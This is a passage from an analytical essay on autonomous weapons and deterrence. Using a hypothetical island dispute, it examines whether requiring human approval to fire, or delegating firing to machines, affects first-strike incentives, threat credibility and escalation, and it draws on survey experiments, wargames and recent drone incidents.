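A better defence makes a first strike less rewarding. If the approving state's guns shoot down missiles and uncrewed drones automatically, as its rule allows, its loss from suffering a first strike may fall from 160 back to 100, which would raise its threshold back to 0.4. Automatic defences of this kind don't threaten a state that keeps its forces away.

Kallenborn gives further reasons why autonomy might help the defender. Defensive weapons do not have to move and can guard ground that their owners know well, so they should be cheaper to build in large numbers. The defender can also alter the surroundings to confuse the attacker's machines. But swarms may overwhelm defences, and a good tactical defence can protect an invasion fleet as well as a harbour. He considers the overall effect unclear, which seems right, because neither side knows how future drones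 will do against future guns. The effect on crisis stability depends on where the approving state puts its automatic guns. Placing them around its own ports is mostly reassuring, but placing them on ships that escort a landing force makes an attack safer to launch.

Automatic defence could also give people more time. Horowitz argues that software which detects a launch sooner might restore some of the decision-maker's lost minutes. In the strait, a system that distinguished fishing boats from warships an hour earlier would help a human operator more than it would help a machine that decides in a second.

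Forces that can survive a first strike reduce the incentive to strike first even more. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, called for strategic forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory". He had nuclear forces in mind, but the logic applies to patrol vessels. If the approving state can lose every uncrewed vessel in the strait and still blockade its rival's ports with submarines and mobile missile launchers, it can take its time. If this reduced its loss from suffering the first strike to 60, it would strike only when it put the chance of an attack above 0.67, even though its operators were no faster.

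Horowitz similarly concludes that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. This argument is the strongest reply to the claim that human approval invites a first strike, because it does not require operators to become faster. However, submarines and mobile launchers are expensive, and being able to punish an attack does not prevent the loss of the islet. A delegating state that wants only the islet may think that its rival will accept the loss once the patrol vessels are gone. The approving state then has to deter the attack by threatening punishment with its surviving forces, and that threat has to be credible.

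### Dropping the rule in war

The approving state could also abandon its rule once fighting starts. American officials have long felt pressure to do so. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, who said in March 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he conceded that the country might face "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would have to decide how to compete.

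In a public survey, Morgan and colleagues at RAND asked Americans about two situations that could create this pressure. They asked whether the military could ethically use autonomous weapons when the enemy was winning a battle with such weapons, and when the enemy was winning without them. A rival has a reason to keep its own weapons under human control if the approving state would relax its rule only in response to autonomous attacks, but gains nothing from that restraint if the approving state would relax the rule whenever it was losing.

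A human-approval rule that ends with the first shot removes most of the long-term disadvantage. Ten drones may get through in the first raid, but automatic guns will fire on the second. But the delegating state can foresee this and may decide that its advantage will last only a day. That gives it a reason to make the first attack as large as possible and to launch it before the approving state's alert reaches the level at which the rule lapses.

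Alternatively, the delegating state may assume that its rival has already changed the setting in secret. It would then expect a quick response, so the rule would give it no reason to strike first. But the rule would not reassure it either, and it would worry about its rival's false alarms as much as it would with any delegating state. The approving state would have the disadvantages of human approval during the crisis, and its rival would give it little credit for keeping the rule.

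A late switch also has practical risks. Crews who have never used the autonomous setting in a crowded strait will not know how often it makes mistakes there. A machine that wrongly attacked one neutral contact in 1,000 during trials might attack one in 100 in bad weather and heavy traffic. At 50 neutral contacts a day, it would make a wrongful attack every two days on average, while neutral states are deciding whose side to take. The approving state could practise with the setting in peacetime, but its rival would probably see the exercises and conclude that the rule was temporary.

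Someone must also have the authority to relax the rule. If only the head of government can relax it, an attack on the capital or its communications could leave the whole fleet waiting for approvals that never come, which gives the rival a reason to aim there first. If every captain can relax it, the fleet can keep fighting even if its communications are cut, but the rule lasts only until one captain believes his ship is about to be hit.

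## Whether handing the decision to fire to a machine makes a threat more believable

Besides speed, the delegating state can claim that its threats are more believable. If its vessels will fire on any warship that crosses a line, its rival doesn't have to wonder whether a minister will lose his nerve. When a state requires a minister's approval to fire, its threat depends on a decision that nobody has made yet, and the rival may suspect that the minister will refuse.

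The claim that handing the decision to fire to a machine makes a threat more believable rests on an old argument in deterrence theory, that a state can gain by giving up some of its freedom to choose. The argument is strongest for threats that would be foolish to carry out, such as nuclear ones, and weaker for threats made with patrol vessels in a strait. For any weapon, the argument works only if the machine also holds its fire when the rival obeys.

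### Giving up the choice

Thomas Schelling illustrated the argument with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window should win, because the other driver now knows that only he can prevent the crash. Throwing away the wheel is a *commitment*, a step that makes a threat believable by removing the option to back down. It works only if the other driver sees it in time and hasn't already done the same.

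Because governments can rarely bind themselves so completely, Schelling also described a "threat that leaves something to chance". Two mountain climbers are roped together, and one wants something from the other. If he threatens to jump, the other won't believe him, because the fall would kill them both. But if he moves closer to the edge, either of them might slip, and the other may give in to end the risk. Raising a shared risk like this is called *brinkmanship*. Sacks notes that in the Cold War the element of chance came from people, such as an officer who might act on his own or a third party who might force a response. Autonomous weapons add the chance that software will do something its owner did not foresee.

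A state that relies on commitment needs a machine that does exactly what the state announced, while a state that relies on brinkmanship can use one that nobody fully trusts.

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a state can show that it means what it says. It can *tie its hands* by doing something that makes it harder to back down later, such as making a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking. That punishment is called an *audience cost*. It can also *sink costs* by spending money or moving troops now, an expense it bears whatever happens next. In the strait, sending twenty vessels to the islet sinks a cost, and setting them to fire automatically ties the owner's hands.

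Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, apply this to nuclear weapons. Other ways of tying hands, such as a public threat or a high state of alert, still leave a person to decide whether to launch, who may refuse because retaliation would destroy the country. A computer will not refuse for that reason unless someone programs it to take that cost into account. They quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who wrote that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

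### The gap that deters

A short calculation shows when such a threat works. A defender draws a line around the islet. A challenger gains *g* by crossing it and loses *c* if the defender's vessels fire on its ships. If it crosses, it can expect

*g* − *c* × P(fire if crossed).

Holding back does not bring complete safety, because the vessels might fire by mistake. If the challenger holds back, it can expect

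−*c* × P(fire if not crossed).

Holding back is the better choice only if the second amount is larger than the first, which rearranges to

P(fire if crossed) − P(fire if not crossed) > *g* / *c*.

Let *g* be 10 and *c* be 50, so the gap between the two probabilities must exceed 0.2. These values and the other numbers below are invented.

| Who decides to fire | Fires if crossed | Fires if not crossed | Gap | Challenger expects from crossing | Challenger expects from holding back | Result |
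|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant human | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.14 | +2.5 | −0.5 | crosses |
| Reliable machine | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | −35 | −2.5 | holds back |
| Erratic machine | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −35 | −37.5 | crosses |

The two machines are equally likely to fire on a ship that crosses, so in the usual sense their threats are equally credible. The erratic one still fails to deter, because the challenger is hardly any safer if it obeys. In practice, a challenger that expects to lose heavily either way would look for a third option, such as leaving the strait or destroying the vessels from a distance. Likewise, the climber's companion has a reason to give in only if doing so brings them both back from the edge.

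The hesitant human can deter while remaining much less likely to fire than a machine. If the challenger thought he would fire on a crossing with a probability of 0.25, the gap would be 0.24 and the threat would work. A larger punishment also reduces the gap required. With *c* at 100, the required gap falls to 0.1, and even the original human deters. With *c* at 1,000, which is closer to the scale of a nuclear attack, a gap just above 0.01 is enough. This is one reason a small chance of nuclear use can be frightening when a small chance of losing a ship is not.

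These probabilities are the challenger's beliefs, which may be wrong, and an angry or desperate government may not weigh them at all. But the condition separates the likelihood of punishment for crossing from the safety of not crossing, which people tend to conflate when they call a threat "credible".

### The Soviet precedent

The closest thing to a real case is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had activated the system, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear attack. If these registered a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Some form of the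 system may still be in use.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI systems that interact, treats Perimeter as an automated commitment with little chance to override it once triggered. That goes too far if Schwartz and Horowitz are right about the bunker, since the official there could in principle have refused to launch. On their account, the machine judged whether an attack had happened and whether anyone senior was left to respond, but a person still decided whether to launch and was therefore in the loop, in the sense used for patrol vessels.

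Perimeter is therefore better evidence that a nuclear power will delegate in advance than that it will let a machine fire. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated nuclear launch authority in various circumstances, but to people. The Soviet system was meant to guarantee retaliation after a first strike had killed the leadership, when there would be little left to lose by retaliating. By contrast, a state that threatens force to take or keep an islet is threatening to start a conflict that it would still have good reasons to avoid.

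### Sacks's blockade

Sacks analyzes how autonomous weapons would affect a conventional threat. In his scenario, a defender blockades an area with uncrewed vessels in permanent autonomous mode, programmed to attack any foreign craft that comes within a set distance. An aggressor approaches with crewed ships, and the defender has tried to tell it that the vessels will fire automatically. Sacks sorts the possible outcomes by whether the vessels' lethality is predictable and whether the defender has conveyed that it is.

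| Sacks's name for the case | Vessels perform predictably | Aggressor believes that they do | What follows, according to Sacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripwire Deterrence | yes | yes | Both sides know where the line is and what crossing it will bring |
| Tripwire Bluff | no | yes | Deterrence lasts until the aggressor learns the truth |
| Single-Side Uncertainty | yes | no | The aggressor must decide without knowing what the vessels can do |
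| Brinkmanship Deterrence | no | no | Neither side knows how the vessels will react |

He considers Tripwire Deterrence the most stable of the four, because neither side is acting on information that the other lacks. His view fits the deterrence condition. Suppose the vessels perform like the reliable machine in the earlier table. If the aggressor knows this, it sees a gap of 0.85 and stays away. If it puts the chance that they work at only 0.2, and thinks they would otherwise never fire, it sees a gap of 0.17 and crosses. The vessels then fire with a probability of 0.90, so the defender is likely to face a battle that it would have avoided if the aggressor had believed the threat.

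The bluff can fail in two ways, and Sacks discusses only one. If the vessels tend not to fire when they should, the aggressor may find out and call the bluff, as he says. But unpredictable vessels may also fire when they should not. They might then attack an aggressor that trusted the defender's assurances and stayed outside the line, which would expose the bluff even though the aggressor never called it.

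Tripwire Deterrence has weaknesses of its own. A vessel that predictably fires on anything crossing the line will also fire on a ship that has lost its engine and drifted over. An aggressor that knows the firing distance can stop just outside it and destroy the vessels with longer-range missiles. The blockade then deters crossing but is still unstable, because it rewards a first strike. And if both states in the strait set automatic zones around the same islet, each covering the other's patrol route, more reliable machines make a battle more certain.

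So the claim holds only when there is a clear line, the aggressor can stop before it, and the aggressor can't easily destroy the vessels from beyond it. Under those conditions, a known and reliable tripwire is probably safer than any of the alternatives Sacks lists. He does not compare it with a blockade whose vessels need human approval to fire. Because the vessels he describes are permanently autonomous, the aggressor never has to consider whether the defender might switch them off. He also deduces his four cases from theory and has no data on how real commanders would respond.

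### An automated threat over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz studied this question in three survey experiments. Their scenario is set in 2030, after the war in Ukraine has ended. Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, which has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

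In one version, Putin keeps the decision to launch. In the other, he has announced that Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Respondents who read the first version also learned that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order, while those who read the second learned that the agencies had confirmed that the system was on. All respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether Britain should join in crossing it.

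| Study | Respondents | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | Willingness to cross the line | Belief in use by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, September 2023 | 800 UK citizens | 12.3 points higher with automation | lower; 20% "strongly opposed" crossing, against 10.9% without automation | over 13 points higher |
| 2, February 2024 | about 1,060 UK citizens | higher | lower, but not significantly | higher |
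| 3, October 2024 | 117 UK Members of Parliament | 39.1% against 38.5%, not significant | about 9 points lower | 28.2% against 26.3%, not significant |

The second study was a harder test because the researchers removed the statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They also removed the matching statement about Putin from the other version. They made these changes because a real system might well include an override. Citizens still found the automated threat more credible, but the evidence that it made them readier to back down became too weak to support a conclusion. Because there were only 117 Members of Parliament, each of them read both reworded versions, in random order.

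The Members' answers are hard to explain with the theory that automation makes people back down by making a threat more believable. The Members thought nuclear use about equally likely whether or not the threat was automated, yet they were less willing to cross the line when it was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, since nobody can reason with one, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have expected that an unprecedented automated threat would be easier to cite to voters as an excuse for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment was not designed to distinguish between them.

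The first study raises another difficulty, because automation increased the perceived chance of nuclear use after a crossing by 12.3 points and the perceived chance of mistaken use without a crossing by over 13. The deterrence condition depends on the gap between these two probabilities, which did not grow. The automated threat looked more dangerous to the average citizen, but backing down did not look any more worthwhile. The Members' averages show a similar pattern, with a gap of about 12 points for the human threat and 11 for the automated one.

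Citizens in the first study nevertheless became less willing to cross. They may have assumed that if NATO stayed out, Russia would soon turn the system off and end the danger of a mistake, so backing down would be safer after all. Schwartz and Horowitz expect fear of accidents to help the side making the threat, which probably requires that backing down reduce the danger in this way. Or people may respond to dread without comparing the two probabilities. If so, an erratic machine would deter better than one would expect from the probabilities alone, at least in a survey.

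Making the threat explicit had a considerable effect of its own. In *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the study, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) report that respondents first read a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. After it, 35 per cent of citizens in the first study thought nuclear use more likely than not if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat, automated or not, the figure was 56 per cent, and support for crossing fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Among the Members of Parliament, the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 34.3 per cent after the vague warning. An explicit threat raised it by about four points, and automating the threat added almost nothing.

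In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an essay for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the changes in attitude "meaningful but modest". That fairly describes the citizens' results but perhaps slightly overstates those of the Members of Parliament, who are closer to the people such a threat would need to convince.

### From a nuclear launch to a patrol vessel

The experiments cannot show that automation would do the same for conventional weapons, a possibility Schwartz and Horowitz raise but leave to later research. There are several reasons to expect a smaller effect in the strait.

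Automation can remove doubt about whether a threat will be carried out, but that doubt is much greater for nuclear threats than for conventional ones. A leader who orders a nuclear attack on another nuclear power may be ordering the destruction of his own country. A captain who fires on a warship that has crossed a declared line is taking a serious step but not a suicidal one. If the rival already thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the captain will fire, that is easily enough to deter it, and a machine that raises the chance to 90 per cent does not change the rival's decision.

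The respondents in the automated condition also knew that the system was on, because the scenario said that two governments' intelligence agencies had confirmed it. A captain in the strait would seldom have such confirmation, because autonomy settings are hard to observe. Intelligence agencies might learn about a single national launch system over months of work, but a fleet's patrol vessels can change settings several times a day.

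Some of the respondents' reaction to the scenario may have been dread that came from films about computers that start nuclear wars. An automatic gun on an uncrewed boat is less likely to cause the same dread, particularly among naval officers who have worked with automatic guns for years. The respondents were British civilians and politicians imagining an attack on their own country, so their answers are a poor guide to how an admiral would treat a risk to one ship.

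Automating the decision to fire adds less to a conventional threat than to a nuclear one, but a rival may be more willing to believe the state has done it. A state would have to be reckless to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, so its rival has good reason to doubt that it has. Letting a patrol vessel fire automatically is much less drastic, so a claim to have done so is easier to believe. Schwartz and Horowitz also regard the risks of automated drones as much smaller than those of automated nuclear launch.

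### Switching it off

The most obvious objection to using a machine to commit to a threat is that its owner can switch it off. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that automation does not remove human choice, since people must design the system, activate it and refrain from using any override. Automating the decision to fire adds little to a threat's credibility if the adversary suspects that the owner can still stop the machine.

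The possibility of a recall weakens the threat less than one might expect. With the reliable machine from the earlier table, if the challenger thinks the owner might recall the vessels as the challenger's ships reach the line, the chance of fire after a crossing falls in proportion. If the risk of mistaken fire stays at 0.05, the challenger still holds back as long as it puts the chance of a recall below about 72 per cent. An owner who is quite likely to lose his nerve can still deter because the machine will fire unless he acts to stop it, while a hesitant human making the decision to fire would have to act to start the shooting. Leaders who are divided, asleep or cut off from their fleet will tend to leave things as they are.

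A rival that jams the approving state's links prevents that state's vessels from getting permission to fire, but jamming the delegating state's links prevents its vessels from receiving a recall and makes the commitment firmer than the owner intended. If the rival was relying on the owner to back down at the last moment, it would have removed the owner's only means of doing so.

The owner could make the threat even firmer by removing the recall altogether. But few governments would want a fleet they cannot stop, and the risk of mistaken fire would rise because nobody could correct an error in progress. Past a certain point, each step that makes the vessels more certain to punish a crossing also increases the danger to those who do not cross.

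### Whether the rival believes the claim

A state that has not delegated anything can still announce that it has. If automated threats bring an advantage, states will be strongly tempted to bluff, because bluffing brings the benefit without the risk of an accident. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a state is unlikely to prove its claim by sharing the program's source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it, and that leaders are known to dislike giving up personal control.

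They list things that might make the claim believable anyway:

- a demonstration or test of the system;
- public statements that would embarrass the leader if they turned out to be false, and private ones to the target government;
- stakes high enough to explain the risk, as when a state is losing a war;
- a regime that is known to distrust its own officers;
- a record of truthful claims in the past, or intelligence that confirms this one.

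The threat can deter a rival who is not convinced that the reliable machine is on. Suppose the rival puts the chance that it is on at *q*, and otherwise expects the hesitant human. The gap is then 0.14 + 0.71*q*, which exceeds 0.2 once *q* is above about 0.085, so a belief of one in ten is enough. The example favors the bluffer, because the hesitant human was already close to deterring the rival by himself. If the rival thought the human would never fire, *q* would have to be above 0.24. Even so, the example supports Schwartz and Horowitz's view that an uncertain claim can still work.

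The threat can still work when the rival has both doubts. If the rival sees a 50% chance that the machine is on and a 50% chance that its owner would recall it, the gap is 0.27.

However, such claims become less effective with repeated use. If rivals learned that only one such announcement in twenty was true, the next one would leave the gap at about 0.18 and they would cross. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* makes the related point that capabilities outsiders cannot verify deter more than they should if the rival overestimates them, and less if the rival underestimates them. The owner does not control which of these happens. If the rival ignores a real commitment and crosses, the machine will still fire.

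### Rivals that answer in kind

An automated threat might succeed at first but leave the state that made it worse off later, because the other side rearms. Schwartz and Horowitz expected to find signs of this and mostly did not. Compared with an explicit threat under human control, automation did not significantly raise citizens' sense of threat from Russia or their support for military spending, and it did not reduce their support for nuclear disarmament. They think feelings about Russia were already so strong after any nuclear threat that automation could add little to them. Both kinds of explicit threat did raise support for military spending compared with the vague warning. The Members' survey had a limited number of questions and did not cover this subject.

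The surveys do not rule out that automation harms the state that uses it. They measured opinion a few minutes after people had read a story, while rearmament takes years and depends on ministries and budgets. Their questions also covered spending in general, but not the response that matters most for the strait, which is that the rival also delegates the decision to fire.

If automatic fire gives the delegating state an advantage, the state that requires human approval has a reason to drop that requirement. Both would then have given up their ability to back down. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* suggests that autonomous weapons might make a state's threats more credible when only that state has them. When both sides have them, it predicts that each will be tempted to make small probing attacks that look low in risk, which makes a crisis less stable. Committing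 first helps only if the second state sees the commitment and chooses to give way, which it may not do if its government is proud or has made its own commitment at about the same time.

### The approving state's reply

The approving state can answer that its response only has to be likely enough to deter, not certain. In the example, the perceived chance that its officers would fire on a crossing had to rise from 0.15 to a little over 0.21. Without giving up the decision to fire, the state can raise that chance by publicly promising to defend the islet, approving attacks on particular ships in advance, or keeping crewed ships nearby, since their loss would be hard to ignore.

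States that rely on human decisions routinely use costly signals to show resolve. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, give the example of NATO's response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. NATO placed about 40,000 troops under its command in the east of the alliance and more than 100,000 on heightened alert, which its secretary general described as a message to Moscow. The researchers also caution that there is little evidence that audience costs, the political penalties for backing down from a public threat, are usually large enough to commit a government to fight. A public promise alone may therefore do little to make a threat believable.

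As Fearon recognised, tying hands can also force a defender to fight when it would rather give way, because some challengers will cross whatever it threatens. To see how much this can matter in the running example, suppose that in 100 crises, 10 challengers will cross regardless and 90 follow the deterrence condition.

- The reliable machine deters the 90 but fires on 4 or 5 of them by mistake, and fires on 9 of the 10 who cross. There is shooting in about 13 or 14 crises.
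- A human who fires on a crossing with a probability of 0.25 also deters the 90. He fires on about one of them by mistake, and on 2 or 3 of those who cross. There is shooting in 3 or 4 crises, and in 7 or 8 the defender loses the islet without a fight.
- The hesitant human deters nobody. All 100 cross, and there is shooting in 15 crises and a bloodless loss in 85.

A defender that cares only about the islet would choose the machine. One that also wants to avoid war might well prefer the human, provided he is just credible enough. This is risky for the approving state because the margin is narrow. If the rival's estimate of its resolve slips from 0.25 to 0.20, the gap drops below 0.2 and everyone crosses.

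Sawada and colleagues propose a form of automation that might help with this, because it commits the state to a signal but lets people decide whether to fight. Before a crisis, when the government does not yet know how much the islet will matter to it, it fixes a rule that links its future resolve to visible actions. For example, a flotilla sails if the government turns out to care a great deal, and otherwise stays in port. Normally a signal has to involve enough sacrifice to stop a bluffing government from copying it. Under a fixed rule, a bluffing government cannot choose its signal, so the signal can work with little sacrifice.

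In their model, this means that a state very likely to be resolved saves money by taking the costly action only if it is unresolved, so that doing nothing becomes the sign of resolve. They suggest that laws or automated algorithms could enforce such rules. An algorithm might issue warnings that set costly measures in motion, or even fire off ammunition without hurting anyone. If the defender can't create audience costs large enough to rule out bluffing, this arrangement leaves it better off than audience costs do and makes war less likely. If it can, tying its hands with audience costs still gives it the better payoff.

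The idea is ingenious, but somebody has to tell the algorithm how resolved the government is, and a government that wants to bluff has good reason to overstate its resolve. The American system of alert levels, which Sawada and colleagues cite as a building block, shows how much discretion officials usually keep. During the Cuban missile crisis, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, advised against lowering the alert immediately because the Soviet Union would notice, but wanted the bombers to stand down soon because the alert was using up spare parts. He was deciding what to signal as he went along, which the proposal is meant to prevent.

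The state that requires a person to approve firing has a better case on assurance, the promise that a rival who complies will be left alone. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists assurance as one of the requirements of deterrence, and in the condition it means a low probability of firing when nobody has crossed the line. A person can ask a drifting ship what is wrong with it, and can also doubt the instruments. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear strike, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. A machine programmed to report or retaliate on the same data would not have waited.

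Assurance still matters after the shooting starts, because a challenger that has crossed the line and lost a ship will turn back only if it expects that doing so will stop the firing. Vessels programmed to fire inside a zone give a simple form of this assurance, since a ship that leaves the zone is safe. But a damaged ship may be unable to leave, and its captain may want to surrender or ask for time to rescue the crew. A human operator can agree to a pause in these cases even if the program doesn't provide for one.

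The same flexibility gives the challenger hope of avoiding attack, because if an operator will listen to a captain with a broken engine, a captain with a working engine may tell the same story. The approving state therefore has to persuade its rival that its officers are patient in doubtful cases and firm in clear ones, which is harder than building a reputation for either alone. The threat also depends on the radio link. While the link is down, the approving state's vessels will not fire on a crewed ship unless an operator has already approved the attack. Without that approval, the rival can be confident that its crewed ships are safe, so the vessels pose no threat to them.

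## What it means to attack a weapon with no one aboard

A state can require human approval for every shot without putting anyone aboard the vessel. Its operators may sit in a bunker 300 kilometres away, consider each shot carefully, and be in no danger when the vessel sinks. Human control affects what the vessel will do to a rival, but the owner's response if the rival sinks it depends partly on whether anyone was aboard.

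Strategists disagree about how the absence of a crew affects deterrence and escalation. Some think uncrewed forces weaken deterrence, because a state that risks no lives shows little resolve and its rival can attack with less fear of retaliation. A RAND wargame suggested that crewed systems may deter better. Others think uncrewed forces make a crisis less likely to escalate, because the owner has no deaths to avenge. Both groups assume that a government will respond mildly to the loss of a machine, and both could be right if a crisis then produces more attacks but smaller ones.

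### Troops who are there to be attacked

The best-known tripwire force is the American garrison in West Berlin. Thomas Schelling asked in *Arms and Influence* (1966) what its 7,000 soldiers could do against the Soviet army, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would compel the United States to respond. Strategists also compared such a force to a plate-glass window, which a burglar can break easily but not quietly. The image is associated with Glenn Snyder, whose *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) examined how deterring an attack relates to defending against one.

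Snyder wrote in 1961 that a tripwire was there to implicate nuclear powers from outside the continent "by means of something stronger than a treaty contract", not to show that an attack had taken place, which would be obvious. An uncrewed vessel with a camera can show very well that an attack has taken place, but it is much less clear that its loss would implicate anyone.

But dead soldiers may not bind a government as firmly as Schelling thought. In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast point out that leaders can talk the public out of revenge, and that voters also care about the cost of a war. After losing troops in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew its peacekeepers without a public backlash. After attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 men in 1941, President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation,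 and naval recruitment fell by 15 per cent.

Even an attacker that expects a response may go ahead if it can win quickly. It can seize territory before reinforcements arrive, presenting the defender with a *fait accompli*, and the territory may make its new position easier to defend. Reiter and Poast give the example of islands, which applies to the islet in the strait. They argue that deterring such an attack takes a force large enough to change the local balance. On their account, North Korea held back in 1949, when many American troops were in the South, and attacked in 1950, when only a small force remained.

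They also dispute the example of Berlin. Soviet and East German archives show leaders worrying about refugees and recognition but not discussing an invasion of West Berlin, even as a contingency, so the garrison had no planned attack to deter. This is a fair correction, although the garrison may have made an invasion so plainly unattractive that nobody planned one.

Survey evidence supports the same conclusion. *The tripwire effect* (2023), by Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward, reports experiments in which Americans read about attacks on US troops abroad, with details that varied between respondents. Reading about the attacks raised support for further intervention far less than policymakers commonly assume, if at all. Their preprint, *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), found a modest increase that was more consistent with a desire for revenge than with concern for reputation.

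Some scholars still defend tripwires. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that nationalism makes even a small force politically binding. In *Being There*, Gartzke and Kagotani (2017) found, using data since the Second World War, that deterrence failed less often for American allies when more US military capability was on their own territory, and more often when it was only nearby. But forces on an ally's soil bring both soldiers at risk and the means to fight, while an uncrewed fleet brings only the means to fight.

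If Reiter and Poast are right, taking the sailors off patrol vessels weakens deterrence less than one might fear, provided the vessels can stop a landing. The preprint's result is less reassuring, because a government that responds to an attack mainly out of revenge has little reason to respond when nobody has died. Concern for its reputation could still give it a reason, since a rival that sinks a vessel and suffers nothing may doubt the owner's resolve whether or not there was a crew.

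### Seven games about a lost aircraft

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested how military planners respond to the loss of a drone or a crewed aircraft. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, Katunia, a fictional state in a territorial dispute with an American ally, uses a surface-to-air missile to shoot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft in the ally's airspace. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. Three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

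All three teams that lost the crewed aircraft recommended military strikes, and two of them also planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that lost the drone recommended strikes. One officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." These teams proposed measures such as condemning Katunia at the United Nations, threatening sanctions, raising the alert level and flying another mission to show resolve.

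Seven games is a very small sample, and Lin-Greenberg does not treat the results as statistical proof. But if three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes regardless of what they read, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed games.

The teams that lost a drone joked about it, and none spoke of punishing Katunia. But three of the four worried that a weak response would damage America's reputation, and one threatened strikes if it happened again. Taking the crew away seems to have removed the desire for revenge but not the concern about reputation, though that concern no longer seemed enough to justify a strike.

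Unlike the drone, the crewed aircraft carried people, and they died. To separate the effects of these two differences, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose a response on a five-step scale from no action to a limited airstrike. Officers who read that the pilot had been rescued or captured still chose stronger responses, on average, than those who read about a drone, so shooting at a person apparently matters even when the person survives.

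All the players were American, none had to answer to voters, and the opponent followed a script. The players also responded to only one loss. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if attacks continue, and sooner in a state with a small fleet.

The games deal only with the owner's response. A rival that expects a mild response may attack more often, and Lin-Greenberg reports evidence of this from a separate wargame. In his later book, according to the Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, he expects drones to make conflicts more frequent but generally less intense.

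Whether that is an improvement depends on how many incidents occur and how likely each is to start a war. Suppose crewed patrols in the strait lead to 4 violent incidents in a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of starting a war. The risk of war that year is 34 per cent. If uncrewed patrols lead to 20 incidents with a 1 per cent chance each, the risk is 18 per cent. At 50 incidents it rises to 39 per cent, which is higher than with crewed patrols. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

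### Drones that states have attacked

Two incidents in 2015 offer the closest real comparison between attacks on crewed and uncrewed aircraft. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The comparison is imperfect because the aircraft differed in more than their crews, and a state can disown a drone much more easily than a pilot.

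On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. President Trump ordered a strike and cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. The United States used cyberattacks against Iranian radars and missile batteries instead. Trump said that a person on board "would have made a big, big difference".

Analysts have read this case in two different but compatible ways. *Ladder theory part I* (The World, 2022) argues that the absence of a crew kept the incident from starting a war. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, uses it as an example of *moral hazard*, taking greater risks because one does not bear the consequences. It argues that Iran attacked because nobody was aboard, and misjudged how close it would come to provoking a strike. The case shows that a government may decide not to retaliate for the loss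 of an expensive machine, but may still come within an hour of retaliating.

The collision over the Black Sea in March 2023 is weaker evidence. A Russian fighter hit an American Reaper drone while trying to dump fuel on its sensors. The drone was lost, and the only person in danger was the Russian pilot. The Forge cites Jonathan Panter's argument that Russian commanders probably expected no severe response because no American lives were at risk. If so, they were right, since the United States protested but did not retaliate with force. However, Russian fighters have flown dangerously close to crewed Western aircraft too, so it is hard to know how much the absence of a crew mattered.

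On the night of 9 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace during an attack on Ukraine, and Polish and Dutch fighters shot some of them down. Poland called for consultations with its NATO allies, and NATO strengthened its air defences in the east. Russia denied that it had meant to hit targets in Poland and did not retaliate for the shooting down of its drones. Both sides would probably have reacted more strongly if the aircraft had been twenty crewed bombers. The incident does not prove that Russia was testing NATO, since drones can also go astray.

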